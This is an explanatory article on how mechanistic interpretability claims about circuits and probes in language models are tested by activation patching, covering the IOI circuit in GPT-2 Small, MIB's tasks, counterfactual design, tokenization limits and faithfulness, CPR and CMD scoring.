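# Benchmarks that test circuits and probes by causal intervention, and how results vary across language models

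## Circuits, probes and the interventions that test them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by examining what happens inside it. Most of their claims are about parts of a network. For example, they may claim that a couple of dozen units in a language model determine who receives the gift in a sentence, or that one direction in the model's internal activations represents whether a statement is true. Such claims are hard to check by inspection because nobody designed the network's internals and training produces no documentation of them. A causal benchmark tests them by intervention, with fixed tasks, models and scoring rules. A researcher changes the network's activations and sees whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

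### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, for each token position. These vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total, and its hidden vectors have 768 entries.

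Transformers are convenient to take apart because heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the hidden vector and do not overwrite it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer *L* is

*h*(*L*) = *h*(0) + [*a*(1) + *m*(1)] + … + [*a*(*L*) + *m*(*L*)]

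where *h*(0) is the initial encoding of the tokens, *a*(*k*) is the combined output of the attention heads in layer *k*, and *m*(*k*) is the output of that layer's MLP block. After the last layer the network turns the total at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next. A researcher can replace one term of the sum, let the later layers recompute, and read the consequence off the logits.

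A component is any part whose output a researcher can replace in this way, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. Each component's input is the sum of everything written before it, so it contains a separate contribution from every earlier component. An edge is the connection from one component's output to a later component's input. A circuit is a subset of components and edges proposed to perform a given task.

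A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers describe the hidden vector using new coordinates, called features, hoping that each one tracks a single concept. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction, and the vector's projection onto it measures how strongly the concept is present. A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns, without labels, to express each hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

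A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict one property from a model's hidden vectors, without changing the model. For example, with enough labelled sentences, a researcher could train a probe to predict which of two names occurs twice in a sentence.

### A patch worked by hand

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". This example comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", measures how strongly the model favours "Mary" over "John". It is positive when the model favours "Mary", and a difference of *d* makes "Mary" *e*^*d* times as probable as "John". Because it compares only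 the two names, it does not measure other parts of the prediction, such as whether a name should come next at all.

Activation patching means running the model on one input while setting some of its activations to their values on another input, and it takes three runs in total.

1. Run the model on the prompt above, the base input, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a counterfactual input, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". One word has changed, but the two names have swapped roles and the right answer is now "John".
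3. Run the counterfactual input again, this time overwriting the output of one component with the value saved from the base input.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a widely used software library, carries this out in GPT-2 Small on four sentences of the same shape, each in two versions. The average logit difference is +3.55 on the base inputs, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. On the counterfactual inputs it is −3.55, still scored in favour of the base answer. (The symmetry is built in, since each prompt serves as its partner's counterfactual.) The patched run usually lands somewhere between the two, and the notebook rescales it:

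recovery = (patched − counterfactual) / (base − counterfactual)

If overwriting one head moves the logit difference from −3.55 to −1.42, the recovery is 2.13 / 7.10, or 0.30. That head's output alone moves the model 30% of the way back to the base answer. A recovery of 0 means no change, and 1 means full restoration. If the patched run instead gives −4.26, the recovery is −0.10, which means the head's base activation moved the model further from the base answer.

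Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows where the relevant information is. In the early layers, only the position of the second-clause name matters. At layers 7 and 8 the information moves to the final word, "to", and from then on only that position matters. This move is the main finding, since the early result is nearly automatic: the two prompts differ in one word, and restoring that word's vector at the start amounts to retyping it. Patching one head at a time with TransformerLens identifies a small group of heads that matter, including L3H0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero), L5H5, L6H9, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 and L9H9. The MLP blocks matter little, apart from the first.

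Patching traces only the difference between its two prompts. The next word should be a name in both versions of the apple sentence, so any component that only establishes this has the same output in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. The logit difference also varies between prompts, from 1.72 to 5.77 across the notebook's eight, which is a good reason to average over them.

The direction of the patch also matters. The notebook patches base activations into a counterfactual run to see which ones restore the answer. One can also patch counterfactual activations into a base run to see which ones break it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these are different experiments. The first tests whether an activation is sufficient for the answer, and the second tests whether it is necessary. If the right answer requires two heads, restoring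 only one does nothing, while breaking either one ruins the answer. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back, and breaking only one does nothing.

### Three claims and the tests they need

Researchers could make three different claims about GPT-2 Small and the apple sentence. The first is that a probe recovers the repeated name from the hidden vector at "gave". The second is that head L9H9 affects the answer. The third is that a set of 26 heads accounts for the answer. Each claim needs its own evidence, though it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

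A probe result is a claim that information can be decoded from a model's hidden vectors. Researchers test it by measuring the probe's accuracy on examples it did not see in training and comparing that with a control. Barez and colleagues describe the standard control, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, which trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If this second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy reflects its own capacity to memorise. Even when a probe passes this test, the model may not use the information, because a hidden vector can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. That may not matter for a monitor that only has to flag something, but it does matter for an explanation of the model's behaviour.

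Researchers must intervene on a component to show that it affects the output, either by patching or by ablation, which replaces the component's contribution with zero, an average or some other stand-in. A clear effect is good evidence that the component matters, at least for the prompts used, but the lack of an effect is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The component may need a partner that the patch left alone, or another component may have compensated for it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed all the heads that copy the right name to GPT-2 Small's output, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, normally inactive in this role, took over the copying. Such cases are exceptions to the rule in *PatchLens* (2026), a system for non-experts, that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere.

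Researchers who make claims about features usually predict which change an intervention will cause, not just that the output will change. They write down a simple causal model of the task, with variables such as "position of the repeated name", and claim that a feature carries one of them. Swapping that feature between two inputs should then produce the answer that the causal model predicts.

The claim that a set of components accounts for the behaviour calls for the opposite intervention. The researcher leaves the circuit unchanged, replaces everything outside it, and checks that the behaviour survives. Random sets of the same size are a sensible comparison. Adding up the effects of one-at-a-time patches is no substitute, because it can miss parts of the circuit. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried to recover the known IOI circuit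 by patching single heads. They used swapped names and the logit difference, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. They found three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but only one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output.

### From single studies to benchmarks

The IOI circuit comes from Wang and colleagues, who posted their study in November 2022 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a patching variant that replaces what a component sends along chosen routes and leaves its other outputs unchanged. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven classes. In outline, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and a second group carries that signal to the final position. The signal steers the name-mover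 heads there away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. A few heads push against the right answer, for reasons that remain speculative.

The study's other contribution was a set of criteria for judging a circuit. To run the circuit alone, the authors replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They then asked for:

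- **Faithfulness.** The circuit should perform about as well as the full model. The model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it reached 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model should still behave alike after the same heads are missing from both. This exposes a circuit that leaves out backups, since the full model can fall back on them and the circuit cannot.
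- **Minimality.** Every head should make a difference once some suitable set of other heads is gone. All of them did, by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit did less well on completeness. It held up when random sets of heads or whole classes of heads were removed, but a search for the most damaging sets found gaps between the circuit and the full model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Faithfulness alone would have favored a worse explanation. A smaller circuit, built for comparison without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

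Causal scrubbing, proposed by Chan and colleagues in 2022, tests more detailed hypotheses, which state what information each part carries. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, behaviour should stay the same. Wang and colleagues used the same logic in a small experiment on the heads that detect the repeated name. They suspected that these heads pass on where the name first occurred rather than which name it is. Substituting outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had almost no effect, but changing the position signal caused nearly as large a drop as patching the next group of heads in the chain.

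All this took a lot of manual work. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which starts at the output, patches one edge at a time and deletes the edge if the effect falls below a threshold. Researchers then needed to know which automated methods found better circuits, but they had no common way to compare them. Zhang and Nanda noted that papers tended to use different counterfactual prompts and metrics, and showed that such choices can change the finding. In one test of factual recall, adding random noise to the input instead of swapping in a similar subject made the apparent peak of activity two to five times as high. Mueller and colleagues say they built MIB because comparisons like these were ad hoc. MIB fixes the prompt pairs, models and metrics in advance.

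The narrower benchmarks CausalGym, RAVEL and InterpBench appeared in 2024, and SAEBench, also narrower, followed in 2025. They test different claims, so a method's score on one does not carry over to another.

| Benchmark | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| MIB, circuit track | These components and edges account for the model's behaviour on a task |
| MIB, causal variable track | These features carry a given variable of a causal model |
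| CausalGym | A direction found by a probe or similar method affects the output |
| RAVEL | A feature carries one particular concept, separately from others |
| InterpBench | A discovery method recovers a circuit that researchers built into the model |
| SAEBench | An SAE's features preserve the model's activations and work in practical tasks, including interventions |

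## Choosing tasks, counterfactual inputs and models

A researcher has to choose a task, a set of paired inputs and a model before computing any score. How the score can be interpreted depends largely on these choices, because patching traces only the difference between the two inputs in a pair.

### The tasks

MIB's two tracks share four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, a synthetic multiple-choice task (MCQA), and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions split into Easy and Challenge parts. Mueller and colleagues deliberately chose both extensively studied tasks (IOI and arithmetic) and less-studied ones (MCQA and ARC). The causal variable track adds RAVEL, whose prompts ask for attributes of cities.

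*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each dataset. The paper reports on an MIB competition run by BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models.

| Task | Example | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" → Mary | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
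| Addition | The sum of 13 and 25 → 38 | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 25 minus 13 → 12 | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MCQA | The colour of a brown box, with four options → D | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | What is likely to cause a fever, with four options → a letter | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge | Which skin surface produces the most heat when rubbed, with four options → a letter | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
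| RAVEL | "Paris is on the continent of" → Europe | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 (only one test figure given) | |

An MCQA prompt contains the information needed to answer it. For example, a prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour a box is, and offers gray, black, white and brown as options A to D. The model only has to match the colour to an option and produce that option's letter. ARC questions have the same layout but also require some knowledge of science. Researchers can therefore use the two tasks to check whether the same components turn a chosen option into a letter in both.

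MCQA is also by far the smallest dataset, so small gaps between two methods' scores on it may be noise. If an intervention works on 40 of 50 test examples, the score is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. On 1,000 examples, the margin would be about 2.5 points.

### How the counterfactual defines the task

*IOI* is effectively several tasks, because a researcher can pair the apple sentence with different counterfactual inputs, and each pairing tests something different about the model.

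| Counterfactual input | Its right answer | What differs from the base input |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" | John | Which of the two names occurs twice |
| Third name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave an apple to" | Mary or John | Whether any name occurs twice |
| New pair: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave an apple to" | Alice | Which names are in the sentence |

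Suppose a component detects that a name has occurred before, but not which name. If the counterfactual input swaps the names, patching the component has no effect, and the researcher concludes that it plays no part. If the counterfactual input uses a third name instead, the component's output changes, so patching can reveal its role.

With the new pair, a different part of the mechanism is hard to detect, because Bob is in second place, just as John is in the base input. The heads that Wang and colleagues found to pass on this position would barely show up, even though the model depends on them. The heads that copy a name to the output would show up clearly. Three researchers could each patch GPT-2 Small on IOI using a different one of these counterfactuals and publish three different circuits.

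*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual advice that the counterfactual input should remove the relevant information and otherwise stay as close as possible to the base input. This advice is sound, but the researcher still has to decide which information is relevant, and that decision defines the task.

The counterfactual also determines which logit difference counts as 0% recovery. With swapped names, GPT-2 Small starts from an average logit difference of −3.55, and full recovery means +3.55. With a third name, the input gives no basis for favoring either name, so the starting point should be near 0. A patched logit difference of 1.78 is therefore 75% recovery with swapped names but 50% with a third name. Wang and colleagues measured their circuit's reported 87% against sentences with three unrelated names, so it is not comparable with a percentage measured using swapped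 names.

MIB's circuit track requires counterfactual inputs with a single right answer, because it measures the logit difference between the right answer to the base input and the right answer to the counterfactual input. The third-name sentence has no single right answer. Swapping the names produces a sentence that does, and it makes the test demanding because it pushes the model towards the opposite answer.

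Some researchers avoid choosing a counterfactual prompt by replacing activations with zeros or averages. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this choice may change which circuit a method recovers for the same model and task. The words that fill a template can also change the circuit. When the same researchers varied only how common the tokens were in a copying task, they recovered circuits that had different edges but did the same computation.

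MIB removes this freedom by supplying counterfactuals for every training, validation and test example and pairing each one with a fixed base input. This makes scores on its leaderboard comparable, but a method could rank differently on a version of the task other than MIB's.

### Moving the answer, relabelling it, or both

In the multiple-choice tasks, a set of counterfactuals can separate two explanations that a single counterfactual would not distinguish. MIB's causal model of MCQA has one variable for the position of the right option and another for the letter that the model outputs. In the brown-box prompt, the right option is fourth and its letter is D, so a researcher who finds a feature that affects the answer still needs to know whether it encodes the position or the letter.

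MIB's counterfactuals change the position, the letters or both. A counterfactual that changes both might move "brown" to second place and give the four options the letters K, P, T and M. The researcher takes the feature's value from the counterfactual run, puts it into the base run and reads the output.

| Change in the counterfactual | Right answer to the counterfactual | Output if the feature carries position | Output if it carries the letter | Output if it carries neither |
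|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | B | B | B | D |
| Letters only | M | D | M | D |
| Both | P | B | P | D |

Changing only the position shows that the feature matters but can't separate the two explanations, because both predict B. Changing only the letters separates them, but an answer of D would be ambiguous, since the answer should stay at D whether the feature carries position or does nothing. When both change, each explanation predicts a different letter. An output of B is especially informative because B is the right answer to neither prompt, so the model can produce it only by combining the position from one prompt with the letters of the other.

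Averaging scores over all three kinds of counterfactual can hide this, because a useless feature gets a perfect score for position on the letters-only examples. Arad and colleagues average over counterfactual datasets in this track, so someone judging a claim about position should ask for the result on pairs in which both the letters and the position change.

Arithmetic allows the same kind of test. The sum 13 + 25 involves no carry, but 17 + 25 does. If a feature encodes the carried digit, then moving its value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 48 instead of 38. 48 is wrong for both prompts. A feature that merely copied the second prompt's answer would give 42.

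### What tokenization allows

A well-designed counterfactual input may be unusable with some models, because models do not all split text into the same tokens.

Position-by-position patching requires matching words in the two prompts to occupy the same token positions. If "Mary" were one token and its replacement two, every later word would shift by one position, and a patch at "gave" in one run would be applied to a different word in the other. MIB avoids this in IOI by using only names that are a single token in all of its models. This excludes many names, so IOI results provide little evidence about how models handle names split into several tokens.

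If the score is a difference between two logits, the answer also needs to be a single token, which can be a problem for numbers. Llama-3.1's tokenizer keeps numbers of up to three digits whole, so "38" is one token and the difference between two logits measures the model's preference for 38 over 42. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into digits, so they produce "3" and then "8", and the logit difference at the first step compares only the tens digits, 3 and 4. For the answers 38 and 35, the first tokens are identical, so the logit difference is zero and the pair can't be used to test the model until the second step.

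Arithmetic can still be tested in those models. A carried digit changes the tens digit, so its effect should be visible in the first token, and the causal variable track can check a full multi-token output against the prediction. But the researcher is then studying a slightly different process, in which the model outputs one digit before determining the next.

The multiple-choice format avoids the problem for outputs, because the model answers with a letter however long an ARC option is. The prompts still vary in length, so the last token of the correct option is at a different index in each question. For such cases, the causal variable track accepts a short script that finds the right position in each example.

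### Models that can do the task

MIB uses four language models: GPT-2 Small (about 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). They come from four developers and differ in ability, and interpretability researchers already use them widely. All have public weights, which patching requires, and none is newer than 2024.

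A model that cannot do a task has no mechanism for doing it, and a method would still return a circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore measured each model's accuracy first. According to Arad and colleagues, MIB concentrates on combinations in which the model answers at least 75% of the examples correctly, and the competition kept the same rule. The circuit track scores these pairs:

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
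|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic | – | – | – | Yes |
| MCQA | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARC Easy | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| ARC Challenge | – | – | – | Yes |

That is 11 of the 20 possible task-model pairs. IOI is the only task with scores for all four models, and Llama-3.1 is the only model with a score on every task. Averaging a method's scores by task therefore also averages over different models. If a method does worse on ARC Challenge than on IOI, the cause could be the harder task or the larger model, and only the Llama-3.1 scores allow the two tasks to be compared on the same model.

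In the causal variable track, the competition's results cover RAVEL and addition on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and MCQA on those two models and Qwen-2.5. Gemma-2 therefore has addition scores in this track but no arithmetic scores in the circuit track. This may be partly because Gemma-2 tokenizes numbers digit by digit, and the circuit track relies on a difference between two logits.

The 75% threshold is a rule of thumb, and it is stricter on some tasks than on others. On four-option questions, a model scores 75% if it can answer two thirds of them and picks at random on the rest. If an IOI answer counts as correct whenever the model ranks the right name above the wrong one, picking at random already scores 50%, so a model that can do only half of the examples reaches the threshold. Accuracy on base inputs also covers only half of each pair. If a model's errors on the two halves were independent,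 75% accuracy on each would mean that it got both right in only 56% of pairs. Accuracy on complete pairs is therefore a better guide when setting up a new test.

The rule restricts the benchmark to behaviour that models have largely mastered, so the benchmark doesn't cover what happens inside a model that usually gets something wrong.

Mueller and colleagues mention five models in their abstract, but one is an InterpBench model with a built-in circuit, used only in the circuit track. Their results therefore cover at most four ordinary language models, and fewer for most tasks.

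### Submissions and the private test set

MIB publishes a training set for finding circuits or features, a validation set for tuning methods and a public test set for checking progress. The organisers keep a private test set and run the final evaluation on it.

In the circuit track of BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), participants upload one folder for each pair of model and task. The folder can contain a single file with an importance score for every edge or component, and the organisers then keep the top-scoring ones at each of nine sizes. Or it can contain nine ready-made circuits, with at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the model's edges. In the causal variable track, participants upload a trained featurizer, its inverse (which turns features back into a hidden vector), the indices of the features that are supposed to carry the variable, and code that selects the tokens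 where the intervention is made.

Participants could submit results for only some of the models and tasks, and most did. Of the three teams in the circuit track, one covered nine of the 11 model-task pairs and the other two covered just three: IOI on GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5, and MCQA on Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues caution that the gaps may reflect limited memory or computing time, so a missing score is not evidence that a method fails. But a strong average over those three pairs, all on the two smallest models, gives little evidence of how a method would perform on Llama-3.1.

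The private set protects against some kinds of overfitting, because participants cannot pick the edges that happen to work best on its examples. For IOI, the private set also uses names and objects that appear nowhere in the public training and test data, so a circuit or feature that works only for particular names should lose points. Participants can submit only twice a week, which slows tuning against the leaderboard.

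How much protection a private test set gives depends on the task. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and the addition dataset has more than 41,000 examples, so many sums must occur more than once, and a private example is unlikely to contain a number missing from the public ones. The private sets for ARC give even less protection. The original ARC release has 2,376 Easy and 1,172 Challenge test questions, exactly twice as many as MIB's private sets. MIB seems to have split each test set in half, in which case anyone could recover the private questions by removing the public half from the original.

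A private set also shares every assumption of the public one. It uses the same models and kinds of counterfactual, so a good score does not show that a circuit would still work if the prompt were reworded. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs. New examples also would not expose a featurizer powerful enough to compute the causal variable by itself, because it would compute the variable just as well on those examples. Arad and colleagues raise this risk about non-linear featurizers. Participants upload finished circuits and features, so the evaluation tests those and not the procedure behind them, and it does not distinguish a circuit adjusted by hand for weeks from one produced by a single automatic run.

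## Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers run the model with everything outside the circuit patched from the counterfactual input and measure the logit difference. They then compare it with the logit differences of the full model and an empty circuit, because a difference of 2 could be nearly all of what one model achieves on a task but only a small part of what another achieves.

### The faithfulness ratio

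Let *m* be the logit for the base input's right answer minus the logit for the counterfactual input's right answer, averaged over the test pairs. The researcher needs three values of it:

- *m*(*N*), for the full network *N* on the base inputs.
- *m*(∅), for the empty circuit. Every edge carries its counterfactual activation, so the network behaves as if it had read the counterfactual input.
- *m*(*C*), for the circuit *C*. Edges in *C* work normally, and all other edges carry counterfactual activations.

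Restoring the circuit moves the logit difference by *m*(*C*) − *m*(∅). Restoring the whole network moves it by *m*(*N*) − *m*(∅). Faithfulness is the ratio of these two distances:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

This is the recovery formula for a single patched head, applied to a whole circuit. Mueller and colleagues subtract the logits in the opposite order, which flips the signs of both the numerator and the denominator, so *f* is unchanged.

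The counterfactual has a right answer of its own except in IOI. According to the MIB paper's appendix, the circuit track uses the third-name sentence ("Alice gave an apple to") for IOI, which has no right answer. For this task, *m* presumably compares the two names in the base sentence, and *m*(∅) should be close to 0.

With swapped names, GPT-2 Small's averages of 3.55 and −3.55 give a denominator of 7.10. Five possible circuits would score as follows:

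| *m*(*C*) | *f* | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −4.26 | −0.10 | The circuit pushes the model further from the right answer than the empty circuit does |
| −3.55 | 0 | Keeping the circuit makes no difference |
| 0 | 0.5 | The model has no preference between the names |
| 3.55 | 1 | The average preference is the same as the full model's |
| 5.68 | 1.30 | The average preference is stronger than the full model's |

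Values above 1 occur when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative heads in the IOI circuit. A value of 1 requires only that the averages match, so a circuit could reach it by being overconfident on half the prompts and wrong on the rest. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that averages can hide such failures. Faithfulness can also rank a worse circuit above a better one, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found in circuits from automated methods.

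Wang and colleagues used a difference, which the LessWrong post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* writes as |*F*(*C*) − *F*(*M*)|, where *M* is the full model and *F* is the performance measure. Their 87% figure is *m*(*C*)/*m*(*N*), without subtracting the empty circuit's score. The difference is measured in logits, so its size depends on the task. A shortfall of 0.46 is minor if the full model scores 3.56, but it means the circuit has lost all of the model's performance if the full model scores only 0.46. Mueller and colleagues chose the ratio so that 0 and 1 would mean the same thing everywhere.

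### When the denominator is small

The ratio magnifies noise when the empty circuit scores almost as well as the full model. If *m*(*N*) − *m*(∅) is 7.10, an error of 0.1 in *m*(*C*) changes *f* by 0.014. If the gap is 0.2, the same error changes *f* by 0.5. If the empty circuit scores higher than the full model, the denominator is negative, so worse circuits get a higher *f*.

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. Wu and Barez used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, and marketing questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Their metric was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones, rather than a logit difference.

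| Question | Edges in the circuit | Full model | Empty circuit | Circuit | *f* | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1 the gap is only 0.12, so a modest change in probability produces a score of 2.15. On question 2 the model does better with the counterfactual input than with the real question. The circuit does worse than the model does with either input, yet its score of 1.32 looks like a slight overshoot. The score of −1.57 on question 3 is also extreme, but it reflects a real failure, because the full model strongly favors the right option and the circuit favors the wrong ones.

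The last column shows Wu and Barez's fix, normalized deviation faithfulness, which equals 1 − |1 − *f*| with a minimum of 0. It treats overshoot and undershoot alike and stays between 0 and 1, so one question can't dominate an average. But it doesn't correct a bad denominator, and the 0.68 on question 2 is still calculated from a gap with the wrong sign.

The problem affects task-level circuits less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define faithfulness as a ratio of two averages, so a single prompt with a tiny gap has little influence. MIB mostly uses tasks that the model does well, which keeps *m*(*N*) away from *m*(∅). Anyone who applies the ratio to a new task should also report the two reference values.

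### Measuring size across edges, nodes and neurons

If circuits were scored only on faithfulness, the full model would be the best circuit, so the score also has to account for size. Sizes are hard to compare across methods because some methods select edges, others whole components (nodes), and others single entries of a component's output vector (which MIB calls neurons).

Mueller and colleagues convert all of these to edges. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including part of its output counts as the same part of each edge. The weighted edge count is

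|*C*| = Σ |*N*(*u*) ∩ *N*(*C*)| / |*N*(*u*)|, summed over every edge (*u*, *v*) in the circuit

where *N*(*u*) is the set of neurons in component *u* and *N*(*C*) is the set of neurons in the circuit. Dividing by the number of edges in the network gives the proportion *k*.

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if each attention head has three separate inputs (its query, key and value). Head L9H9, one of those that patching picked out on the apple sentence, feeds three MLP blocks, the three inputs of each of the 24 heads in the last two layers, and the logits, for a total of 3 + 72 + 1 = 76 outgoing edges. MIB's smallest circuit may contain 0.1% of the edges, or 32. A method that selects edges can include only the link from L9H9 to the logits, but a method that selects whole heads has to include all 76 edges, which is too many for the two smallest circuit sizes. A head in the first layer has 409 outgoing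 edges. Mueller and colleagues therefore ran their node methods on neurons, because selecting whole components would have left several of the small circuits empty.

A single neuron of L9H9 counts as 76/768 of an edge, or about a tenth. Circuit sizes can then be compared numerically, but circuits of similar size aren't necessarily comparable as explanations. For example, a circuit with one neuron from every component counts as 1/768 of the edges, or 0.13%, even though it includes part of every component in the network.

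The researcher must also run the circuit at the same level the method used to select it. If the method selected particular edges but the test keeps every connection from the components involved, the circuit can use connections that the method never selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that this can make the circuit look better than it is.

### CPR and CMD

Most methods give every edge an importance score, and a researcher then has to decide how many edges to keep in the circuit. MIB avoids this choice by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes and scoring the whole curve.

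It takes two scores to do this, because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help the model do the task. Others wanted every component that affects the answer, including those that make it worse. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid and give each its own measure:

CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*, from *k* = 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*, from *k* = 0 to 1

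Here *C*ₖ is the circuit containing a proportion *k* of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It suits researchers who want to know what produces a behaviour. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, and 0 is best. CMD penalises a circuit equally for outperforming the model or falling short of it by the same amount, so it is the better choice for finding the model's whole algorithm, including its flaws.

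Computing the exact integrals would require a circuit at every possible size. MIB approximates them using ten sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges. It applies the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas under them. Participants submit only nine circuits because the tenth is the full model, where *f* is 1 by definition.

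Suppose a method's circuits have faithfulness 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.95, 1, 1, 1 and 1 at those sizes.

| Range of *k* | Width | Average *f* | Added to CPR | Added to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.00015 | 0.00085 |
| 0.002 to 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.300 | 0.00090 | 0.00210 |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.00250 | 0.00250 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.700 | 0.00700 | 0.00300 |
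| 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.875 | 0.02625 | 0.00375 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.04875 | 0.00125 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.90000 | 0 |
| Total | 0.999 | | 0.986 | 0.013 |

The smallest circuit recovers only a tenth of the behaviour, but this hardly affects either score because 80% of the axis lies above *k* = 0.2, where almost any reasonable ranking has recovered the task. Both scores therefore give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to understand.

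At the other extreme, a useless ranking has *f* = 0 at every size up to 0.5 and *f* = 1 for the full model. The straight line over the last strip encloses an area of 0.5 × 0.5, so CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. MIB's random baseline, which gives every edge a random importance score, has similar values, with CPR between 0.25 and 0.32 and CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. Both scores should be compared with these values. A CPR of 0.3 is within the random range and does not mean that a method has found 30% of the circuit. A method can also score worse than the random baseline. One method in MIB has a CPR of 0.09 for IOI on Llama-3.1, which is only possible if some of its circuits have negative faithfulness.

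Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object that circuits with 1 to 2% of the components get the same weight as circuits with 50 to 51%. Their circuit recognition score (CRS) averages faithfulness on a logarithmic scale of size, so each doubling of the circuit counts about equally, and it treats any value above 1 as 1. Applied to three invented curves at MIB's ten sizes, it gives quite a different picture:

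| Faithfulness curve | CPR | CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.986 | 0.013 | 0.71 |
| 0 up to *k* = 0.05, then 1 from *k* = 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.074 | 0.39 |
| 0 up to *k* = 0.5, then 1 for the full model | 0.250 | 0.749 | 0.09 |

The second curve finds nothing at all until the circuit contains more than 5% of the network, and its CPR is still 0.925.

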